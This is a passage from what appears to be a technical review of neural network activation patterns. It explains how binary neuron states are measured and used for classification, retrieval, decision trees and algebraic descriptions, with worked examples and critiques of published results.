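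That average overstates how general the effect is. The median ratio is about 2.7, and the four fully connected networks, which are the most similar to the networks in the pattern counts above, had ratios of 1.07, 1.23, 1.05 and 0.71. The lowest was for MNIST, where the patterns fluctuated heavily in the first batches. The four highest ratios, between 7.2 and 12, all came from transformers trained with AdamW at a constant learning rate. AdamW rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which tends to keep the weight changes large even when the gradients are small. Some of the gap may therefore come from the optimizer rather than the patterns. Patterns that settle early also may not group inputs by class.

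With very long training, the number of linear regions near the data can also drop considerably once the training loss is close to zero. Patel and Montúfar reproduce this earlier observation and study it using local complexity, which they define as the density of region boundaries around typical inputs, averaged over small random shifts of the biases. They prove bounds that connect lower local complexity to layers whose outputs vary in fewer directions. Fewer boundaries near the data make neighbouring inputs more likely to have the same pattern, but local complexity doesn't use class labels, so it can't show whether the regions match the classes.

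### The redundancy ratio

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* measures pattern sharing with the redundancy ratio. If n inputs have m distinct patterns between them, the ratio is (n − m)/n. It is 0 if every input has its own pattern and close to 1 if a large dataset has only a few. Take six images and a layer of eight neurons:

| Image | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 11110000 |
| Cat 2 | 11110000 |
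| Cat 3 | 11100000 |
| Dog 1 | 00001111 |
| Dog 2 | 00001110 |
| Dog 3 | 00011111 |

There are five distinct patterns, so the ratio is (6 − 5)/6, or about 0.17. The fraction of images that share a pattern is higher, at two out of six, although the paper's conclusion describes the ratio as that fraction.

Width has a large effect on the ratio. The researchers trained 115 networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and 200 with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10, varying only the width. The ratio was necessarily close to 1 for the narrowest MNIST networks, because three neurons, for example, can produce at most eight patterns for 60,000 images. For the narrowest CIFAR-10 networks, whose patterns covered all five layers, it was only about 0.1 on the training images. Both ratios fell to almost zero as the layers widened.

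Longer training and more training examples also lowered the ratio. The networks trained on more data must have divided the inputs more finely, because the ratio also fell on the test images, whose number did not change. If the regions had stayed the same, adding training inputs would have made collisions more likely. Batch normalization, gradient clipping and weight decay had less effect. When the researchers gave 10%, 20% or 30% of the MNIST images wrong labels, the ratio and the performance of simple classifiers on the patterns both got somewhat worse, but the overall findings still held.

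The result was very different for random inputs drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1, where the ratio in trained MNIST networks was above 0.8. The researchers attribute this to training, which they say shrinks the regions near the data and leaves distant ones mostly unchanged. Their measurements of region diameters agree with this. The short length of the random inputs could also explain the result. Each has a length of at most 1, while a typical MNIST image, with pixels between 0 and 1, has a length of about 9. Near the origin, w·x is small, so a neuron's bias largely determines its state, which would give most of the random points similar patterns. Random inputs of the same length as the images would be a fairer comparison.

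### Unique patterns and shared patterns

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* reports that almost every example has its own pattern, while Mouton and Davel report one or two patterns per class. Both results are right because they describe different parts of the network. Mouton and Davel counted patterns in single layers near the output. The other paper's near-zero ratios come mostly from patterns that join all the hidden layers, or from networks with only one hidden layer. Inputs that differ in any one layer also differ in the joined pattern. So if a wide first layer separates nearly all the images, the full pattern does too, even if the last layer groups many of them together. The layer-by-layer comparison in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, described earlier, fits this explanation.

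Patterns can also be close without being identical. The six images in the table have five distinct patterns, but images of the same animal differ in at most two bits, while every cat differs from every dog in at least six. In a full pattern of 1,000 bits, one flipped neuron is enough to make an input "unique". A lookup table treats that input as entirely new, whereas the flip would barely affect a nearest-neighbour classifier.

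Neighbourhood purity measures this closeness. For each training input, *The Sign Code* takes the k other training inputs with the smallest Hamming distance and computes the fraction that share its label. The network's purity is the average of these fractions over all training inputs. With k = 2, the six images have a purity of 1, because each image's two nearest neighbours show the same animal. Relabelling dog 2 as a cat lowers the purity to 0.67 but leaves the redundancy ratio at 0.17.

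### Pushing same-class patterns apart

Among feedforward networks of many widths and depths trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, those with higher purity tended to have higher test accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.834, where 1 would mean that the networks rank in the same order on both measures. But a network that is too small does badly on both, so the correlation alone doesn't show that shared patterns help a network generalize to inputs it wasn't trained on.

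An experiment in *The Sign Code* therefore disrupted the sharing directly by adding a loss penalty that grows when images of the same class activate the same neurons. Bits have no useful gradient, so each was replaced with a steep sigmoid of the pre-activation. The values from all the hidden layers were then joined into one vector per image and scaled to length 1. The penalty is the average squared dot product over all same-class pairs in a batch. For exact bits, the dot product is the number of neurons active for both images, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers active for each. For example, the patterns 1100 and 0110 have two active neurons each and share one, so their dot product is ½ and the penalty is ¼. For 1100 and 0011, the penalty is zero.

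The penalized network with eight layers of 1,024 SiLU neurons still reached 97% accuracy on the training images, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 82.6% for an ordinary network of the same shape. Its purity with k = 5 dropped to 0.34. Penalized networks with ReLU and GELU also reached at least 97% training accuracy, but their test accuracy fell sharply. Halving the penalty for SiLU did not change the outcome. A network can evidently memorize a training set with scattered patterns, though the networks that did so here generalized badly.

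*The Sign Code* concludes that class-coherent patterns are necessary for generalization. That goes further than the experiment can, because the penalty changes more than which patterns are close:

- It rewards switching neurons off. If each neuron is on for a random fraction p of images, the dot product is about p and the penalty about p². Going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.05 cuts the penalty from 0.25 to 0.0025, without making same-class patterns any less alike than patterns from different classes.
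- It also affects magnitudes. If two images have no active ReLU neurons in common, their lists of outputs have a dot product of zero, so the images lose their similarity in the full outputs as well as in the bits. The fall in accuracy could come from either.
- The penalized networks trained for up to 2,500 epochs, compared with at most 120 in the paper's main experiments. Longer training is unlikely to halve test accuracy by itself, but it is another difference.

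A second version of the penalty, which also counted agreement between neurons that are off, made training unstable in ReLU, SiLU and GELU networks or left enough overlap that they still generalized somewhat. Tanh networks, for which the researchers chose this version, lost less test accuracy. A useful control would apply the original penalty to random pairs of images. This would still push neurons off, but without singling out images of the same class. If test accuracy fell just as far, the loss of class grouping would not explain the drop.

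The grouping does not depend on neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the last layer's outputs for each class shrink towards a single point. In most of the SVHN networks that *The Sign Code* examines, the outputs varied more within classes than between them, which is far from collapse. The paper's better evidence for grouping is that nearest-neighbour classifiers on the patterns were nearly as accurate as the networks. It also reports that most training inputs shared their exact pattern only with inputs of their own class, but this evidence is weak, because an input with a unique pattern passes that test automatically, even in an untrained network.

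### Training without labels, and with random ones

Self-supervised methods learn without class labels. They make two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping or blurring it, and train the network to give both copies similar outputs. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo also push the outputs for different images apart, while SimSiam and BYOL do not. Muthivhi and van Zyl propose that pulling two copies together merges linear regions, because the copies come to share activation patterns, and that pushing different images apart splits regions again. Their region counts, taken on the slices described earlier, only partly support this.

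| Method | Repulsion between images? | Regions, MNIST | Regions, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | yes | 4,297 | 8,080 |
| MoCo | yes | 8,731 | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | no | 3,653 | 10,731 |
| BYOL | no | 3,730 | 20,946 |

On MNIST, the two methods with repulsion have the most regions. On Fashion-MNIST, SimCLR has the fewest of the four methods, which the explanation doesn't predict.

Sharing patterns is useful when images of different classes stay apart, but a second experiment shows that merging can go too far when nothing separates them. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed the part of SimSiam that normally stops the network from giving every image the same output. Within about 150 training steps, only around 5% of the initial regions were left on the slice. A steady decline in the spread of the network's outputs, a common warning sign of this failure, began only around step 400.

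Random labels remove the reason for similar inputs to share a pattern, since two neighbouring points are as likely to have different labels as any other pair. The small networks of Qi and colleagues, described earlier, gained regions when they had a few hundred randomly labelled points to memorize, but lost nearly all their regions when they had 10,000. The count rose from about 1,150 to 1,925 with 2,000 points and fell to 621 with 5,000, so the turning point was somewhere between those two sizes. Plain stochastic gradient descent lost fewer regions than the standard setup. With 5,000 points, after 10,000 epochs, it had 962 regions and the standard setup had 452, both fewer than before training. On two interleaved crescents, a simple dataset with real structure, the regions and the boundary between the classes instead became more detailed together as training went on.

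## Nearest neighbours, clustering and linear classifiers on patterns

If training gives images of the same class similar patterns, a simple model should be able to recover the class from the bits alone. Researchers have tested this mainly with k-nearest neighbours, K-means clustering and logistic regression. These methods rely on different kinds of grouping, so one can succeed where another fails.

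### What each method fits

K-nearest neighbours stores the patterns and labels of the training inputs. For a new input, it finds the k stored patterns with the smallest Hamming distance and takes a majority vote of their labels. It fits no weights, and the only setting to choose is k. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, the training set has five images, and a new image has the pattern 11010010.

| Stored pattern | Label | Neurons that differ | Distance |
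|---|---|---|---|
| 11010011 | three | 8 | 1 |
| 11110110 | three | 3, 6 | 2 |
| 01011011 | eight | 1, 5, 8 | 3 |
| 00010111 | eight | 1, 2, 6, 8 | 4 |
| 00100110 | eight | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5 |

With k = 1 or k = 3, the answer is "three". With k = 5 it is "eight", by three votes to two, and it would be "eight" for any new image, because all five stored patterns vote every time. Dividing each vote by the pattern's distance from the new image changes the answer back to "three" in this example, since the threes get 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and the eights get 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 0.78. High accuracy on new inputs shows that most of them are near patterns of their own class, though the class may be split into several separate groups.

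K-means clusters the patterns without using their labels. It places K centers, then repeatedly assigns each pattern to the nearest center and moves each center to the average of its patterns, until nothing changes. Each entry of a center is the fraction of its patterns in which the corresponding neuron is on. For the five patterns above and K = 2, putting the threes in one cluster and the eights in the other is a stable solution. Each cluster then takes the most common label among its members. This is a harder test than nearest neighbours, because the classes have to form compact groups that the algorithm can find without labels. If one class splits into two clusters, another class may be left without one.

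Logistic regression fits one weight per bit for each class, plus a constant. A class's score is the constant plus the weights of the neurons that are on, and the scores are converted to probabilities. With two classes, a single score is enough. In the example, −3 + 6 × (the state of neuron 1) gives both threes a 95% probability of being a three and all the eights a 5% probability. If the classifier succeeds, the class can be recovered by adding up separate contributions from neurons. Logistic regression cannot learn a rule such as "neurons 1 and 2 are in the same state", because neither neuron alone helps predict the class. Nearest neighbours can handle that rule if the training set covers all four combinations of the two neurons' states. However, Hamming distance counts every neuron equally, while logistic regression can give an irrelevant neuron a weight of zero.

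Training accuracy means little for logistic regression on many bits. For example, a model with eight weights and a constant could fit any of the 32 possible labellings of the five patterns above. The results below are therefore for test images unless stated otherwise.

### Nearest neighbours from MNIST to ImageNet

*Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* trained fully connected networks on MNIST, then classified the 10,000 test images by k-nearest neighbours on the activation patterns of the last hidden layer, choosing k on separate validation images. A ReLU network made 161 errors and nearest neighbours on its patterns made 158, a difference too small to favour either. Nearest neighbours made more errors than the network in the other three comparisons: 154 against 142 for a local winner-take-all network, 131 against 116 for a maxout network, and 65 against 52 for a convolutional maxout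 network.

MNIST is an easy test, though. Nearest neighbours on the raw pixels, without a network, already classifies about 97% of the digits correctly, leaving about 300 errors. Using the patterns instead halves that number.

The CIFAR datasets are harder. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes of 500 training images each. The paper compared nearest neighbours on three versions of the last hidden layer in maxout networks and averaged the test errors over five runs.

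| Classifier | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 9.94% | 34.49% |
| Nearest neighbours on maxout outputs | 9.63% | 37.54% |
| Nearest neighbours on the sums before the maximum | 10.11% | 41.37% |
| Nearest neighbours on patterns | 11.36% | 43.63% |

On CIFAR-100, the patterns do 9.1 percentage points worse than the network. Replacing the output layer with nearest neighbours loses 3.1 points, and using all the weighted sums instead of the largest in each group loses another 3.8. Turning those sums into bits loses only 2.3 more.

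For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the paper used 4,096-bit patterns from existing networks. It classified each test image by a vote among the 100 training images with the nearest patterns, weighted by inverse distance. Top-5 error, the usual measure, is the share of images whose correct class is not among the five ranked highest. It was 19.2% for a network called DeCAF and 29.2% for DeCAF's patterns, compared with 13.5% for a more accurate network and 20.4% for that network's patterns. The gap was thus 10 points for DeCAF and about 7 for the better network, and the paper predicted that patterns would catch up with real-valued activations as networks improved. But in both cases the patterns produced about 1.5 times as many errors as the network, so the relative gap stayed about the same.

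The same patterns can be used for image search (retrieval), which ranks stored images by their distance from a query. An image counts as relevant if it has the query's class. Mean average precision, the standard score, is higher when relevant images come near the top of the list. Over the first five results, the patterns scored 58.3% and a purpose-built method called DiffHash scored 61.0%. Over the first 100, the scores were 46.7% and 49.5%. DiffHash had learned its codes from pairs of images labelled as same-class or different-class, whereas the patterns needed no further training. But DiffHash could only learn a linear projection of the network's features, so a more flexible method might have outscored the patterns by more.

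### Differences between architectures

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* applied nearest neighbours and K-means to five convolutional architectures trained on MNIST.

| Architecture | Nearest neighbours | K-means |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

DenseNet's patterns evidently had neighbours from the same class but did not form ten compact clusters. If all ten digits were equally common and three had no cluster of their own, K-means would score about 70%. The cause may be this network's narrow layers rather than the DenseNet architecture. The layers in its repeated blocks had 3 or 12 filters, while every convolutional layer in the other networks had at least 32.

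The K-means scores may also overstate the accuracy of the clustering. The paper's appendix describes trying every label on every cluster, calculating the accuracy for each pair, and reporting the highest. Taken literally, this gives the accuracy of the best single cluster, which can be far higher than that of the whole clustering. It would explain why K-means beats nearest neighbours on VGG-18's patterns, where a score of 99.95% would mean about five errors in 10,000 images. It would also explain a stranger result for wide fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, where K-means scored around 70% but nearest neighbours and logistic regression, which both use the labels, scored only around 50%. On this reading, even DenseNet's best cluster was only 70% accurate.

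The other two methods don't have this problem. On MNIST, widening a single hidden layer from 3 to 100 neurons raised their accuracy from about 25% to over 90%. The 50% on CIFAR-10 was similar to the networks' own accuracy, so the weakness was in the networks, not the bits. Accuracy also rose with training time and the number of training images. In one set of experiments, nearest neighbours went from about 10% to 45% and logistic regression from 15% to 45% as the training set grew. Larger training sets both produce better networks and give the downstream learner more examples, and these experiments do not separate the two effects.

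### How large the network has to be

The largest comparison comes from *The Sign Code*, which used the last hidden layer and a fixed k of 15. It trained 540 networks, covering three architectures (fully connected, ResNet-18 and vision transformer), four activation functions (ReLU, SiLU, GELU and tanh), three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and five training-set sizes from 1,000 to 50,000, with three random starts for each combination. Nearest neighbours on the bits came close to the network's accuracy throughout, with no consistent advantage for any architecture, activation function or dataset. The results for smooth activations matter most here because the bits were informative even though those networks have no exact linear regions. In the transformers, the bits came from the end of a block, so they are not strictly activation patterns.

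All 540 networks were large for their tasks, with one size per architecture. To test the effect of size, the paper used a separate set of 353 SiLU networks on CIFAR-10, with depths from 1 to 12 and, for the fully connected ones, widths from 4 to 4,096. It measured the absolute difference between each network's error rate and that of nearest neighbours. The difference was large in narrow or shallow networks, and fell below 0.03 (three percentage points) only in networks that were both wide and deep enough.

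According to the paper, the gap shrinks steadily with width and depth, but the results of its check on the choice of k are less consistent. That check used three fully connected networks trained on SVHN, the house-number dataset.

| Width | Hidden layers | Network accuracy | Nearest neighbours, k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 81.7% | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 82.6% | 77.7% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
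| 1,024 | 10 | 83.0% | 82.3% | 82.6% | 82.5% |

The choice of k hardly matters. At eight layers, the network four times as wide has the larger gap, 4.6 points against 0.8 at k = 10. The paper describes the wider network as close to the transition, but its extra width should have taken it further past that point. The difference may be chance variation between training runs, since each result comes from a single network. Most of the 353-network comparison also uses one run per size, so the exact position of the boundary is uncertain.

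A small accuracy gap between the network and the downstream learner also does not establish fidelity. If each is right on 80% of images, their answers may be identical, or they may disagree on as many as 40% of images. Measuring fidelity requires comparing their answers on each image.

### What thresholding costs

Many of these comparisons replace the network's output layer with another classifier and also discard the magnitudes. Isolating the effect of discarding the magnitudes requires training the same kind of classifier twice, once on the real values and once on the bits.

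In an early example, *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) trained linear classifiers on features from an ImageNet network and found that thresholding the features at zero barely reduced performance. In *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, Wu, Lin and Tang (2015) thresholded the last hidden layer of ReLU networks and retrained the output layer on the resulting bits, which amounts to logistic regression. The table lists their results alongside the nearest-neighbour results from *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*.

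| Classifier | Dataset | Error, real values | Error, bits | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | MNIST | 1.21% | 1.31% | 0.10 |
| Nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 10.11% | 11.36% | 1.25 |
| Nearest neighbours | CIFAR-100 | 41.37% | 43.63% | 2.26 |
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 0.89% | 1.63% | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 24.60% | 37.61% | 13.01 |
| Logistic regression | ImageNet | 43.34% | 45.94% | 2.60 |

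The increase is small in every row except CIFAR-10 with logistic regression, where error rises by 13 points. That network was much less accurate to begin with than the maxout network in the second row, and the two also differ in activation function and training, so we can't tell from the table which difference is responsible. When Wu and colleagues fed the CIFAR-10 bits to the old output layer, which had been trained on real values, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 38.0%. Retraining raised it to 62.4%.

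Wu and colleagues recovered the rest by replacing each ReLU with a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. A term in the loss made the line steeper during training, until the function was nearly a step and most outputs were exactly 0 or 1. Bits from the last hidden layer of this network gave 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the original network had with real values. One bit per neuron was therefore enough for the task, but the ordinary ReLU network had put some of the class information into magnitudes, as network A does in the earlier example.

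Using bits may lose some accuracy, but it cuts storage 32-fold, as described earlier. This matters most for nearest neighbours, which has to keep every training pattern. Logistic regression on 1,000 bits and ten classes stores 10,010 numbers regardless of the number of training examples.

Coarser features can also speed up training. *An Out-of-the-box Full-network Embedding for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) combined features from all layers of a network and reduced each to one of three values. A support vector machine, another linear classifier, trained 20 to 100 times faster on these than on the original values. But it trained 300 to 700 times faster on a conventional set of 4,096 real-valued features, so using fewer features sped up training more than making them coarser.

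### Neural activation coding

The networks described so far learned from labels, and their useful patterns were a side effect. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* trains an encoder specifically to produce separated patterns, without using labels. An encoder is a network that turns an input into features for other models.

The method treats each pattern as a message on a noisy line that flips each bit with probability p. A receiver knows the patterns of all the images and must work out which image the sender chose. If p is 0.1 and two patterns differ in one bit, a receiver choosing between them will be wrong 10% of the time. If they differ in three bits, the receiver can pick the pattern that matches most of those bits and will be wrong 2.8% of the time. Patterns that differ in more bits are therefore easier to distinguish after the noise.

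Training maximizes the mutual information between the image and the noisy pattern, which is the amount that the pattern reveals about which image it came from. Write the patterns of N equally likely images as lists of +1s and −1s, c₁ to c_N, and let c̃ be a noisy copy of cᵢ. The mutual information is the average, over images and noise, of

log [ exp(β c̃·cᵢ) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ exp(β c̃·cⱼ) ) ], where β = ½ log((1 − p)/p).

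The numerator is large when the noisy copy is still close to the original pattern, and the denominator grows when the copy is also close to the patterns of other images, which lowers the objective. The objective has a maximum of log N, reached when the receiver can always identify the image.

On its own, this objective would push the patterns of two cat images apart as strongly as those of a cat and a truck. The full method therefore encodes a randomly altered copy of each image, such as a cropped or recolored one. A small second network receives the encoder's features for another altered copy of the same image and predicts each bit of the first copy's pattern. This favors bits that stay the same under the alterations, and images of the same class may share such bits. Calculating the exact mutual information would then take too much computation, so training maximizes a lower bound on it.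 The bound is the log probability that the second network assigns to the noisy pattern, minus the log of that pattern's average probability under the other patterns in the batch. Training uses the tanh of each pre-activation in place of the bit.

The resulting code has 128 bits, or 16 bytes per image. Each bit is the sign of a final output of a small network on top of the encoder, not the on/off state of a ReLU inside the encoder. On CIFAR-10 retrieval, the codes reached a mean average precision of 40.5%. Thresholding the outputs of two contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, gave 34.2% and 32.3%, and the best earlier hashing method, DistillHash, reached 29.0%. The contrastive methods beat DistillHash without being trained to produce retrieval codes, perhaps because they also learn from strongly altered images. On FLICKR-25K, a set of web photographs, the new codes scored 70.8% and DistillHash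 70.0%, with both methods starting from a network already trained on ImageNet.

The paper's linear-classification results use the encoder's real-valued features, with the small network removed, rather than activation patterns. Neural activation coding reached 93.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.8% for SimCLR and 91.6% for MoCo-v2, but on ImageNet it reached only 65.0%, compared with 66.6% for SimCLR and 67.5% for MoCo-v2. Linear classification was best when each bit flipped with probability 0.1, while retrieval was best at 0.4, close to the 0.5 at which the message becomes pure noise.

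Later work on binary codes for image search has moved further from the states of individual neurons. *Hashing-Baseline* (2025) takes features from a pretrained network, keeps the directions in which they vary most, rotates them at random and then applies a threshold. *Image Hashing via Cross-View Code Alignment in the Age of Foundation Models* (Moummad, Zaher and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on pretrained features so that related views of an image get matching codes, with a second loss term that keeps the codes varied. *Beyond Post-Quantization* (2026) argues for learning the codes inside the network, because a network trained to produce real-valued features is not optimized for the bits that remain after thresholding. The 13-point loss on CIFAR-10 above illustrates that mismatch. These codes suit image search, but a bit that mixes many neurons is of little use for working out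 what a particular neuron contributes.

### Is success in the last layer surprising?

A network's output layer is itself a linear classifier, so if the network is accurate, its last hidden layer must already separate the classes well. It is therefore unsurprising that a second classifier also does well on that layer's real-valued outputs. Good results on the bits are less expected, because the separation can depend on magnitudes, which the bits omit. The output layer of network A separates its two classes perfectly, yet inputs of both classes have the pattern 10.

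Neural collapse gives the objection more force. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. They found four connected changes:

- The last hidden layer's outputs for each class shrink towards their class average.
- The class averages become equally long and equally far apart, measured from the overall average.
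- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest average.

If collapse were complete, all training images of a class would have the same outputs in that layer and therefore the same bits. Almost any method would then work on the training set.

*The Sign Code* replies that its networks had not collapsed, citing in part the wide spread of outputs within classes described earlier. The same fully connected SiLU networks, trained for 80 epochs on SVHN, also fell short of collapse on two other measures. The alignment between output weights and class averages was mostly below 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Choosing the class with the nearest average gave at most about 70% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the networks. Nearest neighbours on the bits reached 78% to 83% in the three SVHN networks tabulated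 above, which is higher than the class averages reached with real values. A likely reason is that each class formed several local groups instead of one cluster around its average.

This is a good answer for those networks, but it covers only one architecture, one activation function and one dataset. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is a matter of degree and begins before training accuracy reaches 100%. In the comparison of network sizes, fully connected networks could stop training at 95% training accuracy, so advanced collapse is unlikely in them. ResNets continued to 99.5%, so partial collapse could have helped them, but the paper does not report collapse measurements for them.

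*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) stresses that neural collapse is defined only on training data. The nearest-neighbour accuracies are for test images, which could still land near the wrong class after the training set had collapsed completely. Because nearest-neighbour classification on the bits matches the network on those images, the bits preserve much of the network's ability to generalize, whether or not its training outputs have collapsed.

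A good score on the last hidden layer reveals little about how the network separated the classes, because nearly all of that work is done by then. Earlier layers are a harder test. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* found that simple classifiers did poorly on the first layer's bits in fully connected CIFAR-10 networks. Networks trained without labels are also a harder test, because no output layer has pushed their classes apart. Neural activation coding reached 40.5% on CIFAR-10, well above the roughly 10% that a random ranking would give with ten equally common classes. As with Hamming distances, though, the fairer baseline is the score of an untrained copy of the encoder.

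## Decision trees and logical rules over neuron states

Nearest neighbours and logistic regression use every bit of a pattern, so their predictions are hard to explain for a layer of 100 neurons. A decision tree usually uses only a few bits. It is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one neuron, and each answer leads to another question or to a class.

### How a tree grows

A standard algorithm called CART chooses the questions one at a time. For each neuron, it divides the training patterns into those with the neuron on and those with it off, then measures how mixed the classes are in each group. It measures this with the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. The index is 0 for a group with a single class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. The algorithm averages the two groups' values, weighted by group size, and picks the neuron with the lowest average. It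 then repeats this within each group.

Take six images of clothing and a layer of three neurons:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shirt 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shirt 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boot 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boot 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boot 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 is on for three shirts and one boot, a group with a Gini index of 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. It is off for two boots, a group with an index of 0. The weighted average is 4/6 × 0.375 = 0.25. The averages for neurons 2 and 3 are higher, at 0.40 and 0.44, so the first question is about neuron 1. Among the four images with neuron 1 on, neuron 2 is on for the three shirts and off for the boot, so the second and last question is about neuron 2.

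Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if neurons 1 and 2 are both on, the image is a shirt". The conditions on a path also form a partial pattern, which in this example is 11 followed by either state of neuron 3. If several paths lead to the same class, the full rule for that class joins their conditions with "or".

An algorithm that chooses one question at a time can miss useful combinations of neurons. For example, a tree with three questions can express the rule that logistic regression cannot, in which the class depends on whether two neurons are in the same state. But neither neuron lowers the Gini index by itself, so the algorithm may start with an irrelevant neuron that happens to correlate with the class in the training data. Li, Song and colleagues (2022) point out two more weaknesses in their survey of ways to combine networks and trees. Questions far down the tree are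 chosen using few training examples, and an input sent down the wrong branch cannot return to the right one, so a single flipped neuron near the top can change the answer.

### The two small networks as trees

Two questions are enough to reproduce network B from the earlier example:

1. Is neuron 1 on? If so, answer "positive".
2. If not, is neuron 2 on? If so, answer "positive", and otherwise "negative".

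This tree agrees with the network on every possible input, because B's pattern determines the class.

No tree on network A's bits can do the same. The inputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) share the pattern 10, so every tree, however deep, gives them the same class, although the network gives them different ones.

A tree that compares the neurons' outputs with 0.5 does reproduce A. At most one of A's two neurons is on at a time, so the sum of their outputs exceeds 0.5 exactly when one of the outputs does. Exact conversions of a whole ReLU network into a tree also avoid the problem, because they keep the linear function that applies in each region.

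### A tree for every layer

Mouton and Davel build a separate tree for each layer of a network:

1. Record the layer's pattern for every training image.
2. List the distinct patterns and label each with the most common class among its images.
3. If a smaller tree is wanted, delete the patterns that occur in fewer images than a chosen threshold.
4. Run CART on the remaining patterns, with equal total weight for each class and no limit on depth.
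5. For each branch, show the average of the training images that follow it.

Within a class, step 4 gives the same weight to a pattern with one image as to a pattern with thousands. Rare patterns can therefore add many questions to the tree, which is the reason for step 3.

The table gives averages over three training runs for MNIST networks with ten layers of 100 neurons.

| Layer | Questions, all patterns | Test accuracy | Questions, threshold of 100 images | Test accuracy |
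|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,682 | 89.60% | no patterns left | – |
| 2 | 1,341 | 95.67% | no patterns left | – |
| 3 | 184 | 97.47% | 6 | 61.05% |
| 4 | 33 | 97.77% | 9 | 94.79% |
| 5 | 14 | 97.85% | 9 | 96.41% |
| 10 | 9 | 97.81% | 9 | 97.28% |

A tree needs at least nine splits to tell ten classes apart, so the last layer's trees, with nine each, are as small as they can be. The layer 3 tree with the threshold has only six splits, so it can predict at most seven of the ten digits, which accounts for much of its poor result. The first layer's tree has 4,682 splits on only 100 neurons, so the same neurons recur in many branches. It classifies every training image correctly but does clearly worse on test images, which suggests that it has largely memorized the training set.

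Because the networks make no training errors, a tree's accuracy on the training images equals its fidelity. The full trees have a fidelity of 100%. Raising the threshold to 1,000 images leaves an average of 15 patterns in the last layer, and the resulting trees have a fidelity of 97.97%. For test images, Mouton and Davel report only accuracy, so the fidelity is unknown.

The first split in one last-layer tree tests neuron 66, which is on only for zeros. Other neurons in the tree are on for several digits. The tree for the fifth layer of the same network has extra branches for a few atypical images, and a threshold of 100 removes them.

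The average images show which digits follow a branch, but little about what switched the neuron. An average of many zeros looks like a zero whichever part of the digit the neuron responds to. And if neuron 66 is on for every zero and no other digit, "neuron 66 is on" only restates the class. Mouton and Davel note that attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed, could replace the averages.

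### Neural ideals

A set of equations can replace a list of rules. In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026), Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla collect the patterns that each class's examples produce and describe them with polynomials that are zero on exactly those patterns. The mathematics comes from *The neural ring* (2012), where Curto, Itskov and colleagues used it to study the firing patterns of brain cells.

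The variables x₁, x₂ and so on are the neurons' states. The arithmetic uses only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Each pattern corresponds to a product with a factor of xᵢ for each neuron that is on and 1 − xᵢ for each neuron that is off. The pattern 101 gives x₁(1 − x₂)x₃, which equals 1 for 101 and 0 for every other pattern.

Each pattern that the class lacks has one such product, which equals 1 on that pattern and 0 on all of the class's own patterns. The class's neural ideal contains every polynomial formed by multiplying these products by any polynomials and adding the results. It also contains xᵢ² − xᵢ for each neuron, which is zero for both of the neuron's states. A much shorter list of polynomials, called generators, may produce the same ideal.

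The paper works this out for a network that computes exclusive-or. The two inputs count as neurons 1 and 2. Neuron 3 is on if at least one input is 1, and neuron 4 is on if both inputs are 1.

| Inputs | Pattern | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0000 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1010 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0110 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1111 | 0 |

Class 1 has two of the 16 conceivable patterns, so the ideal starts from 14 products. They reduce to four generators: x₄, 1 − x₃, x₁x₂ and 1 − x₁ − x₂. Setting these to zero means that neuron 4 is off, neuron 3 is on, the inputs are not both 1, and exactly one input is 1. The third condition is redundant because multiplying 1 − x₁ − x₂ by x₁ gives x₁ − x₁² − x₁x₂, which equals x₁x₂ in this arithmetic. A tree on the two hidden neurons would be simpler, since only class 1 has neuron 3 on and neuron 4 off.

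Yerrapati and colleagues state a theorem that a network assigns an input to a class if and only if all the class's generators are zero on the input's pattern. The "only if" direction follows from the construction, because every input of the class has a pattern in the class's set. To prove the "if" direction, they assume that inputs assigned to other classes have patterns outside the set, which is true only if no pattern occurs in more than one class.

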